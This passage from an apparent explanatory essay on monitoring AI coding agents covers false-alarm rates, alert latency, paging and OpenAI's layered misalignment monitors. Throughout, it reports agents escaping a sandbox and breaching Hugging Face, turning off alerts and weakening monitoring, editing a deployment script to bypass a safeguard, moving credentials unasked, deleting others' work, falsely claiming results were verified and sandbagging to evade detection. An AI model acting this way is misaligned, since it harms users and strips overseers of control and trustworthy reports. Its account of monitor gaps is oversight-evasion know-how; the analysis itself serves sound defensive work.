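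To test the fourth premise, Axelsson collected published results for real detectors, using the most favorable value wherever a study gave a range. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the requirement, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. The problem has persisted. In their survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

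The third premise had less support. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, and relied on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

Axelsson also conceded that the choice of what to count as one event needed more work. With agents, this choice can change the result a great deal, so a false alarm rate means little unless its publisher says whether it is per action or per session. Suppose the monitor checks each action rather than each session, a session has 200 actions, and the 0.1% false alarm rate applies to each action. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. Out of ten million sessions, 1.8 million would then have false alarms, instead of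 10,000.

### When a doubtful alert is worth sending

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, describes a dilemma in which responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. How to respond depends on how serious false alarms and missed failures are.

Let q be the probability that a session contains a real deviation, given everything the monitor has picked up about it. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, mostly the overseer's time, and C_miss the cost of a miss. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA, because it wastes effort only if the session is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of q × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

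(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_miss

and rearranging this gives

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The company should then send an alert even when it is almost 98% likely to be false, for the same reason that people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds.

The monitor in the worked example doesn't meet even this low standard. It gives a plain yes or no, and each of its alerts has a 0.94% chance of being true. If the company investigated all of them, it would handle 10,000 false alarms to avoid 95 misses. A miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, so avoiding 95 misses saves only as much as 4,750 false alarms cost, and the company would lose less by switching the monitor off. The alerts are worth investigating only when a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a false alarm, which is plausible for a leaked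 customer database but less so for a few lost drafts.

The formula assumes that a correct alert takes no effort to handle and prevents the entire loss. If half the damage has usually happened before somebody responds, a correct alert prevents 25 units of loss rather than 50, and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4%. The monitor's scores also have to be real probabilities. If a language-model reviewer rates a session as 2% likely to be bad, somebody has to check that about 2 in 100 such sessions are.

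There is also an unstated premise that the overseer reads the ten-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. Each false alarm does the same amount of harm only if that is true. If the overseer tires, each additional false alarm also makes it more likely that a real alert will be wrongly dismissed. Axelsson predicted something similar, that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate every one.

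### A better detector or a more cautious one

The company could reduce its false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before sending an alert, or by building a monitor that more reliably distinguishes bad sessions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out signals from noise, treats these as separate changes. The first raises the *criterion*, which is the score above which the monitor sends an alert. The second increases *sensitivity*, which is how far the scores of bad sessions lie from those of harmless ones.

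In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of bad sessions follow a curve of the same shape with a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures sensitivity. With the criterion at c,

recall = Φ(d′ − c) and false alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A false alarm rate of 0.1% puts the company's criterion at 3.09. Recall of 95% means that the average bad session scores 1.645 above the criterion, so d′ is about 4.74.

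The table shows the results for the ten million sessions when the company changes the criterion, the sensitivity or both. Total cost counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50, so it would be 5,000 with no monitor.

| Monitor | d′ | c | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.74 | 3.09 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.94% | 10,250 |
| Same sensitivity, criterion at the 2% threshold | 4.74 | 3.97 | 78 | 22 | 355 | 18% | 1,455 |
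| Same sensitivity, half of alerts true | 4.74 | 4.36 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 50% | 1,815 |
| More sensitive, half of alerts true | 5.92 | 4.28 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 50% | 345 |

Setting the criterion by the cost formula gives the lowest total cost possible at the original sensitivity. The weakest alerts sent are only 2% likely to be true, but most are stronger, and overall precision is 18%. Even at this setting, the monitor sends more than four false alarms for each real case. If the company raised the criterion until half the alerts were true, it would avoid 290 more false alarms but miss 13 more deviations, and the total cost would rise. To reduce false alarms without missing more deviations, the monitor would need greater sensitivity.

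These exact figures depend on the bell curves, and a false alarm rate of a few in a million depends on the strangest harmless sessions, which may not follow any simple curve. Axelsson considered it an open question how far the general results of detection theory apply to intrusion detection. The trade-off between recall and false alarms depends less on the shape of the curves. A developer can plot recall against the false alarm rate at every criterion, which gives a *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Changing the criterion moves the monitor along its curve, and a more sensitive monitor has a higher curve.

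The distinction also helps in comparing existing monitors. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash but missed more short attacks. By the formulas above, d′ is about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro, so on those prompts Pro was hardly better at recognising attacks and mainly applied a stricter criterion for flagging them.

### Flags in 54,218 replayed tasks

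Serious deviations appear to be rare in at least one large body of agent work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, the researchers kept the conversation up to the final turn and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra write that turn again, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then graded each new turn for misaligned behaviour on the company's scale from 0 to 4.

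| Share of tasks with a flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

At severity 3 or above, the monitor flagged about one task in 740 for Sol and one in 1,600 for Astra. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Lower-severity flags, which often concern overstated confidence or success, were far too common for the base-rate argument to apply. The most extreme case of the argument is severity 4, which covers behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every severity-4 flag that OpenAI's monitor has raised was false.

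A flag rate is not a failure rate. It includes harmless tasks that the monitor flagged and leaves out failures that it missed:

flag rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Many combinations of failures and monitor errors could produce Astra's 34 flags. If 30 were correct and the monitor caught 95% of real failures, there were about 32 failures. If only 10 were correct and it caught 20%, there were about 50. The count does limit how high the false alarm rate could be. A rate of 0.1% would flag about 54 harmless tasks out of 54,218, so the monitor's false alarm rate for severity 3 is almost certainly lower than that on this traffic.

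The comparison between the models is more trustworthy than either count, but only if the monitor works equally well on both, which is doubtful. OpenAI judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and the system card reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If all the flags were correct, the monitor's recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for Sol to account for the whole gap. In a test based on what the models did after a second model blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. False alarms could also make the improvement look smaller than it was. If 20 flags for each model were false, the remaining counts would be 53 and 14, a fall of 74% rather than 53%.

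Replayed tasks can also differ from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the replay method on ChatGPT conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

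A replay of this size can miss rare failures entirely. If one task in 100,000 went badly wrong, as in the worked example, a sample of 54,218 tasks would have a 58% chance of containing none. The same monitor also becomes less precise if developers make failures rarer. Reducing the number of bad sessions in the example from 100 to 50 would halve the true alerts but leave the 10,000 false ones, lowering precision to 0.47%.

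### When nobody knows the true rate or the right label

Estimates of the base rate for agents vary widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts that included public coding sessions, found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of the public sessions. The term covers any weakening of monitoring or review without the user's permission. That is 30 times Astra's rate of severe flags, but the studies looked at different agents and used different definitions, and one counted whole sessions while the other counted final turns. Either figure may also be wrong, since both come from AI judges. With the same monitor, at 95% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, a much larger share of alerts would be false at the lower rate than at the higher one.

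| Assumed base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.001% (the worked example) | 0.94% |
| 0.063% (as if Astra's flag rate were its failure rate) | 37% |
| 1.9% (severe monitor evasion in public sessions) | 95% |

Most of this monitor's alerts are false only if fewer than about one session in 950 is bad. A company that assumes without measuring that most of its alerts are false could be ignoring alerts that are mostly true.

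Investigating the alerts shows how many are true, but not how many failures were missed. To estimate the misses, the company has to audit a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. OpenAI does a version of this. It sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its activation probes to a more careful AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

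Random audits are better at finding common misses than rare ones. In the worked example, a 5% audit would cover about 500,000 sessions but have only a 23% chance of including any of the five misses. If an audit of n sessions finds no misses, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would require examining about 300,000 sessions without finding a miss.

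Sampling unevenly can make better use of the auditing effort. The company might audit one in ten of the sessions that scored just below the criterion and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each miss in the first group would then count as ten, and each miss in the second as 1,000. Williams and colleagues propose this method, called stratified sampling, for replays. The estimate is still unreliable if it depends on a single miss that counts as 1,000. No sample can reveal a failure that requires a tool or situation absent from the recorded sessions.

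Tests with deliberate misbehaviour measure recall more directly, because the testers know the right answer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot confidently measure misses in open-ended real traffic without more of these tests. The tests so far suggest that recall varies too much between kinds of misbehaviour for one number to describe it. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor with the full transcript caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks, the first layer of the production monitor caught fewer than half the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection.

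Ordinary sessions have no such answer key. In one of the severity-3 cases from the replay, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from a branch, a separate line of code, that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and tried to use it. Reviewers might disagree about whether to treat this as disabling a safeguard or as doing what the user had asked. OpenAI also found that many apparent misses in one of its monitoring tests came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the correct answers, for example about which file operation needed the user's confirmation.

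Several people should therefore label the same cases without seeing the monitor's output or each other's labels. Their overall agreement rate can be misleading when deviations are rare. If two people each mark 10 of 10,000 sessions as bad and have none in common, they agree on 99.8% of sessions but on none of the 20 that either of them marked. It is more useful to measure how often they agree on sessions that at least one of them marked.

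Having more than one reviewer label each session also protects the audit from the base-rate problem, which affects auditors as much as monitors. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless sessions would report about 500 false misses in the 5% audit, where the expected number of real misses is 0.25. If a second reviewer made equally rare mistakes on unrelated sessions, the two would agree on a false miss only about once every two audits. In practice, ambiguous sessions would mislead both reviewers, so when they agree on a miss, somebody still needs to ask the user what the instruction meant.

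## How fast an alert reaches someone who can act

An agent can delete a working copy of a project in seconds, so even an accurate alert may come too late to save it. *Latency* is the time from a deviation until an overseer begins to deal with it. It depends as much on staffing and message delivery as on the monitor.

### The parts of latency

The total is the sum of five delays:

latency = wait for the next check + monitor's running time + further investigation + delivery + overseer's response

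The wait starts when the agent deviates and ends when the monitor next receives some of the agent's work. The monitor then needs time to reach a verdict, and many companies have a slower model investigate a suspicious case before they alert anyone. Delivery is the time the alert takes to get from the company's software to a person's phone or screen. The response lasts until the overseer opens the alert and starts to examine the case.

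The table shows two deviations at a company that checks its agents every 30 minutes and whose only overseer starts work at 9 a.m. (The figures are invented.)

| Part of the delay | Deviation at 2 p.m. | Deviation at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 15 min | 15 min |
| Monitor's running time | 1 min | 1 min |
| Further investigation | 8 min | 8 min |
| Delivery | 1 min | 1 min |
| Overseer's response | 5 min | 6 h 35 min |
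| Total | 30 min | 7 h |

A monitor that ran in one second instead of one minute would barely change the afternoon total. Checking every 15 minutes instead of every 30 would save seven or eight minutes in the afternoon and nothing at night, because the overseer would still start at nine.

#### The wait for the next check

If checks come every T minutes and a deviation is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for the next check is T/2 minutes. The wait can be much longer if the monitor runs only at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back to the user.

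Take an agent that completes nine turns of 5 minutes and one of 4 hours. The average turn lasts 28.5 minutes, which might suggest an average wait of about 14 minutes. But the long turn takes up 240 of the 285 minutes, so 84% of deviations would happen during it and would wait two hours on average. The overall average is

(45/285) × 2.5 + (240/285) × 120 ≈ 101 minutes

An extra check every 30 minutes during the long turn would reduce this to about 13 minutes.

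OpenAI's internal monitor used to run only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. Diario TI reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found this when they tested the version in use up to 21 July 2026.

Frequent checks require processing many more tokens if the reviewer rereads the whole transcript each time. If an agent produces 1,000 tokens a minute for eight hours, a single review at the end would process 480,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far every 30 minutes would take about 4.1 million, and every 10 minutes about 11.8 million. A reviewer that reads only the newest part processes each token once, however often it checks, but it may miss that a late command contradicts an early instruction.

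#### The overseer's working hours

Few companies have someone ready to respond at all times. Imagine an overseer who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and answers immediately during those hours. If alerts are equally likely at any time of the week, 76% arrive outside working hours. Alerts on the four 16-hour weeknights wait 8 hours on average, and alerts during the 64-hour weekend wait 32 hours. The average over the whole week is

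(64/168) × 8 + (64/168) × 32 ≈ 15 hours

People start more agent runs during the day, which would lower this figure, but long runs continue after everyone has gone home. Improving the monitor can't shorten this part of the delay. The company has to either pay someone to be available or let software pause the agent until a person arrives.

### Checking before or after an action

A *blocking check* holds an action until the monitor has evaluated it, while *asynchronous monitoring* lets the agent continue during the evaluation.

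Blocking checks suit outputs that do nothing until somebody receives them. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic, for example, uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Agents are harder to check this way because they take many actions and each check makes the user wait. With 200 actions in a session and three seconds per check, the user would wait ten extra minutes. Checking only deletions, payments, outgoing messages and uploads might mean ten checks and a half-minute wait, but somebody would have to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

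The two methods also differ in which harms they can prevent.

| Harm | Blocking check | Asynchronous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes unsaved work on three machines | Can prevent all of it | Can perhaps save the second and third machines |
| An agent publishes confidential results | Can prevent publication | Can prompt someone to take the page down, after others may have read it |
| An agent copies a large database over several hours | Can prevent it if the first upload already looks suspicious | Can stop the copying partway |
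| An agent gains access it should not have and uses it the next day | Can prevent the access | Can prevent the later use |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company told a model built for long tasks to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead and also submitted the results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, which would have been ample time for an asynchronous alert. An alert could do much less once the results were public. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

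A check before each action can still fail if it considers that action alone. OpenAI reports that a long-running model can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor reviews what the model has already done, but a pause can still prevent the next step.

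Developers can give asynchronous monitoring more time by making actions easier to undo. If deleted working copies stay in a holding area for a day, someone who receives an alert an hour after the deletion can still restore them. An email system could wait ten minutes before sending an agent's messages. Neither measure helps with a payment that has to go through at once, and a user who needs an immediate reply may object to the email delay.

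### OpenAI's internal monitoring in March 2026

OpenAI has published more detail than most companies about how quickly its alerts reach people. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use. The more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The monitor checked actions after the agents had taken them, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI hoped lower latency would eventually allow checks beforehand.

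By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level. A safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the moderate cases. Many of these came from OpenAI staff who had deliberately provoked misbehaviour to test the monitor.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a few people could examine carefully. The low number doesn't show that the monitor caught most problems. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately. But employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor is needed most for deviations they would overlook.

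### The October 2026 system, layer by layer

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the incident. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the newer system into four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

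**Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tuned to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Anything they flag goes to the next layer, along with the random 5% sample of unflagged traffic. The probes add almost no delay. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that they inspected every token a model produced. However, NDTV Profit explains that two kinds of traffic skip this layer because the probes are so sensitive: internal Codex use and frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

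**Layer 1** is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For the two kinds of traffic that skip the probes, this review is the first check. It runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space in its context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once), which allows extra checks during a long turn. OpenAI is working towards running these checks at least every 30 minutes.

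**Layer 2** is an investigating agent. It can review the monitored agent's full history across context windows, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. It could find, for example, that an apparent break-in was an exercise the researchers had set. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour that is worth studying but not immediately dangerous.

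**Layer 3** handles sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, measurements from the computers involved, and records of earlier incidents. For example, if a transcript shows an attempt to reach a forbidden site, the network log can show whether the connection succeeded. After this comparison, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. For work that skips this layer, the investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

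Each layer after the first delays the cases it examines but reduces needless alerts. A company could avoid the risk of waiting by pausing the agent while the later layers work. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts at OpenAI do pause the affected work automatically. In August, the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

Most of this monitoring is asynchronous, partly so that training does not have to wait for every investigation. OpenAI also wants to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct. It has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in a reward system while concealing this in their reasoning. If a flag lowered a model's reward, training would favour misconduct that the monitor could not detect. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged example in the training data.

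### How fast OpenAI's alerts have been

The published times can't simply be added together or compared, because they measure different stretches of the process.

| Published time | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (August target) | A concern surfaces | The system issues an alert |
| 30 minutes (August rule) | Teams receive an alert about a critical security boundary | Teams pause the activity, unless they have ruled the alert false |
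| Usually within 15 minutes (October) | The system raises an initial high-priority alert | The page reaches the security and training teams |
| Within 15 minutes, then 3 more (September case) | A model reaches the internet | A person starts reviewing the flag |
| About 30 minutes (replay of the July incident) | Agents first leave their sandbox | The system alerts the security team |

Under the August targets, a dangerous activity could go on for an hour after a concern surfaced without anyone missing a deadline. The time between the deviation and the first sign of concern would add to that hour.

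The September case gives the clearest measurement of full latency, from incident to human review, at no more than about 18 minutes. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run was still going, so the team could investigate and intervene, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This was a single success in frontier training, where staff are on call around the clock, and other kinds of work have less on-call coverage.

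OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations involved in the July incident. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through the strengthened system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. The real breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes an alert then would have left enough time to interrupt the agents.

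That is plausible, but the replay is weaker evidence than the September case. OpenAI ran the test itself, after strengthening the system with knowledge of the incident. The replay also didn't test whether staff would misjudge an alert or be asleep when it arrived. The 30-hour margin would cover a weeknight, but an alert sent on a Friday evening to a team paged only during working hours would wait more than 60 hours, until after the breach.

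Better coverage could therefore matter more than sending alerts a few minutes sooner. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. The earlier external test shows why such statements need checking. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed.

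### Evidence from other developers

Anthropic also monitors its agents internally, and it let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to internal information (METR, 2026). The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence about how robust the monitoring is, but it doesn't show how long an Anthropic employee takes to receive and open an alert.

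Google's tests of the Gemini probes measured errors and how much computation they needed, which is reasonable for a system that classifies requests automatically. The Stanford monitor for brain scans depends more on people, since a warning helps a patient only once a radiologist acts on it. The test included no radiologists, so it didn't measure response times. For a patient with a bleed, the order in which radiologists open the scans could matter more than the speed of the five extra networks.

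OpenAI's times are not a reliable guide to the rest of the industry, because the company has a large security staff, controls the models it monitors, and can see its agents' reasoning. A hospital that buys detection software, or a small company that rents an agent, has none of these advantages.

### Severity levels and paging

A *severity level* is a rank that determines who hears about an alert and how urgently. Support departments have long used them. Akamai, a company that delivers websites and online services for other businesses, promises to respond to problems in its most serious category, P1, within two hours, day or night. It offers live support for low-impact P3 problems only during local business hours. Customers with a P1 problem have to phone to be sure of a timely response, because an urgent message can sit unread in a queue of ordinary ones.

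OpenAI's monitor grades how bad an agent's behaviour was, with 4 as the worst grade, while the company's incident levels set how fast someone must respond, with P0 as the most urgent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), P0 is the only level that pages the security team immediately. Severity and urgency can differ. For instance, an agent that has permanently deleted a file may have done more harm than one that has just obtained a password it should not have, but the password is more urgent because the agent can still use it.

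A severity level based only on the harm so far can be too low. In one replay, OpenAI's monitor for long-running models failed to flag a model that couldn't find a resource, explored other machines under its owner's account, and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI judged this low in severity, and its description doesn't suggest that the model damaged anything. But the case of the virtual machines began similarly. A better rating would also depend on what the agent has permission to do next.

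*Paging* means sending a message designed to interrupt someone, usually by ringing a phone until the person acknowledges it. A rota determines who is *on call*, or obliged to respond, at any given hour. If that person doesn't acknowledge the page within a set time, the software pages someone else. If each person misses one page in ten, independently of the other, adding a second person reduces the share of unanswered pages from 10% to 1%. The second person can't help if the same network failure silences both phones.

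False alarms limit how widely a company can use paging. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Pages about most other traffic go out only during working hours, and pages about internal Codex traffic are switched off. In the replayed Codex tasks, the monitor flagged about one in 1,600 of Astra's turns at severity 3. At that rate, 20 million tasks over five months would produce more than 80 flags a day. The later layers would dismiss some of these, but if even a quarter remained, they would cause about 20 interruptions a day.

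OpenAI monitors all its internal Codex traffic but may not tell anyone promptly about a serious deviation there. If an agent is deleting an employee's files, a report that the security team opens the next day would do little to help that employee. Messaging the employee directly would be faster than paging a central team.

When nobody responds, software can stop the agent instead. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists both automated safeguards and human review as ways for monitoring to prevent harm. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September that a priority alert during training both notify someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30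 minutes. This would cap the delay even if everyone were asleep, but it would sometimes halt harmless work overnight.

ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. With a stop this fast, most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

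Some flags don't require paging anyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags during a training run to identify new kinds of misbehaviour and to help decide whether to continue the run or change it. A slow rise in overstated claims of success belongs in that kind of review, because waking someone at night about it would not help.

### Who should receive the alert

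The best recipient for an alert depends on what the overseer has to know and be able to do. When an agent misunderstands an instruction, as with the virtual machines, the user can usually judge the situation fastest. A pause button in the alert would let the user pause the agent without calling anyone.

An alert should not go only to the user when the user is part of the problem. If an employee has an agent upload customer files every Friday against the employer's rule, the employee would learn nothing from an alert. The employer, as the operator, needs the alert because it set the rule and can withdraw the agent's access. The user may also be away, so alerts about fast-moving damage need a second recipient with the authority to stop the agent before asking what the user wanted.

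The developer's security team can best handle problems that go beyond one customer. If a model starts attacking outside systems, the developer can restrict it everywhere and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. But developers usually know little about each customer's rules, and sending them transcripts can expose private data.

Inside OpenAI, the company is the developer, the operator and the user's employer, so it can send an alert to any team. For outside customers, NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. When the monitoring system pauses a conversation, it can give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams through a *webhook*, an automatic message from one company's software to another's.

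A webhook delivers the message only to the customer's software, so the customer still has to choose who receives it, set up a rota and decide which alerts justify a phone call. According to Diario TI, the external monitoring covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those made through its Chat Completions API. The monitor may also have less context for customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to keep their data. A customer who receives no alerts should check which of its agents the monitor covers before assuming that nothing is wrong.

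### Checking that alerts arrive

An overseer who receives no alerts can't tell whether nothing has happened or the alert system is broken. An employee on the rota may have left the company, a phone may block calls from unknown numbers, or an expired password may prevent the monitor from sending anything. Deliberate interference can also stop alerts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened its internal monitoring and turned off alerts. Help Net Security notes that in one of those cases the monitor kept recording findings but no one was alerted. Checking that the monitor was running would not have revealed the problem.

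The simplest safeguard is a *heartbeat*, a short signal that the alert system sends at regular intervals to a separate program. If the signal stops, that program notifies someone by another route. This can detect a crash or a lost connection, but not a monitor that has stopped recognising deviations or a failure to deliver pages to the person on call.

A company can test more of the route by inserting an invented deviation into a harmless session, letting the normal monitor find it, and waiting for the person on call to acknowledge the page. The time from insertion to acknowledgement directly measures latency. A test that starts by sending a ready-made message to a phone would skip the monitor and the investigation, so it could succeed even if both were broken. The alert should be marked as a test once the person has acknowledged it, so that nobody shuts down a healthy system.

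How often to test depends on how rare real alerts are. Suppose a company has one serious alert every 100 days on average, and the delivery route breaks at a random moment. With a daily test, the company notices the fault after half a day on average, and the chance of losing a real alert before then is about 0.5%. With a weekly test, the chance is a little over 3%. Without any tests, the company might learn of the fault only after a real alert had failed to arrive and the damage had become visible. Only tests at hours like 3 a.m. check the night rota, but they wake people, so a company might run most tests during the day and a few at night.

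Companies can also compare the monitor's log with the record of alerts people received. If the monitor logged six findings last week that should have paged someone, there should be six pages and six acknowledgements. The monitored agents should not be able to change the program that makes this comparison or the list of people who receive alerts. An agent that can edit both could, accidentally or deliberately, remove a recipient and the evidence that the recipient was missing.

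None of these checks would have helped with the July evaluations, because a monitor that isn't running on an activity produces no findings to compare. To find such gaps, a company needs to compare an independent list of every place its agents run with the list of places the monitor covers. OpenAI plans to go further, according to Help Net Security. It would require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and would automatically terminate any work that didn't meet this requirement.

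## What an explanation of an alert must explain

An overseer who gets an alert in time still has to decide how to respond, which depends on why the alert fired. The question "Why did this alert fire?" can be about the monitor, the monitored system's behaviour, the cause of that behaviour, or what is at stake. The answers for the virtual machines are as follows.

| Question | Answer in the virtual-machine case |
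|---|---|
| What made the monitor fire? | OpenAI's monitor judged the behaviour misaligned, but the published summary omits which part of the transcript led to that verdict. A fixed rule would have fired because machine 5 was not on the user's list. |
| What did the system do? | It could not find machines 1, 2 and 3, chose 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees. |
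| Why did the system do it? | Nobody has established this for the individual run. |
| Why does it matter now? | If the agent has not reached machine 7, stopping it saves the work there. Later, the user needs to look for copies of the lost changes. |

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The fixed rule's answer is exact, but the user would still not know whether the deletion had succeeded. A full log of commands would show what the agent did, but not that it had picked the wrong machines. A warning that machine 7 is next would prompt the user to act quickly, but would not help a developer prevent the next substitution.

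OpenAI published two other summaries from the same monitor alongside the one about the virtual machines, and they have different gaps. In one, a remote job could not read its cloud files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential caches, copied an access-token file and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials. The summary explains what the agent did and suggests a motive, but the overseer would still need to know whether the tokens are still on that machine and who else can read them.

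In the other case, the monitor reported that the agent "actively decided" to describe an equation in a research draft as computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. That is a claim about why the agent wrote the sentence, but an agent that had confused two scripts could have written the same thing by mistake. OpenAI's monitor can read the agent's reasoning and may have had good evidence, but the summary quotes none, so a reader cannot check the claim.

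The right response to an alert depends on what caused the behaviour. Anthropic notes that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the problem and acts anyway. If the agent thought that someone had renamed the virtual machines, a better directory might be enough. If it treated any deletion as allowed unless someone had forbidden it, the developer would have to restrict its permissions or retrain it. OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour in general to overeagerness and permissive reading of instructions. It also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence contributes, and has seen stronger effects when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) emphasises persistence. These causes are all plausible for the virtual machines, but a general pattern does not establish the cause of a single run.

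### Explaining the monitor's decision

#### A trace of the rule that fired

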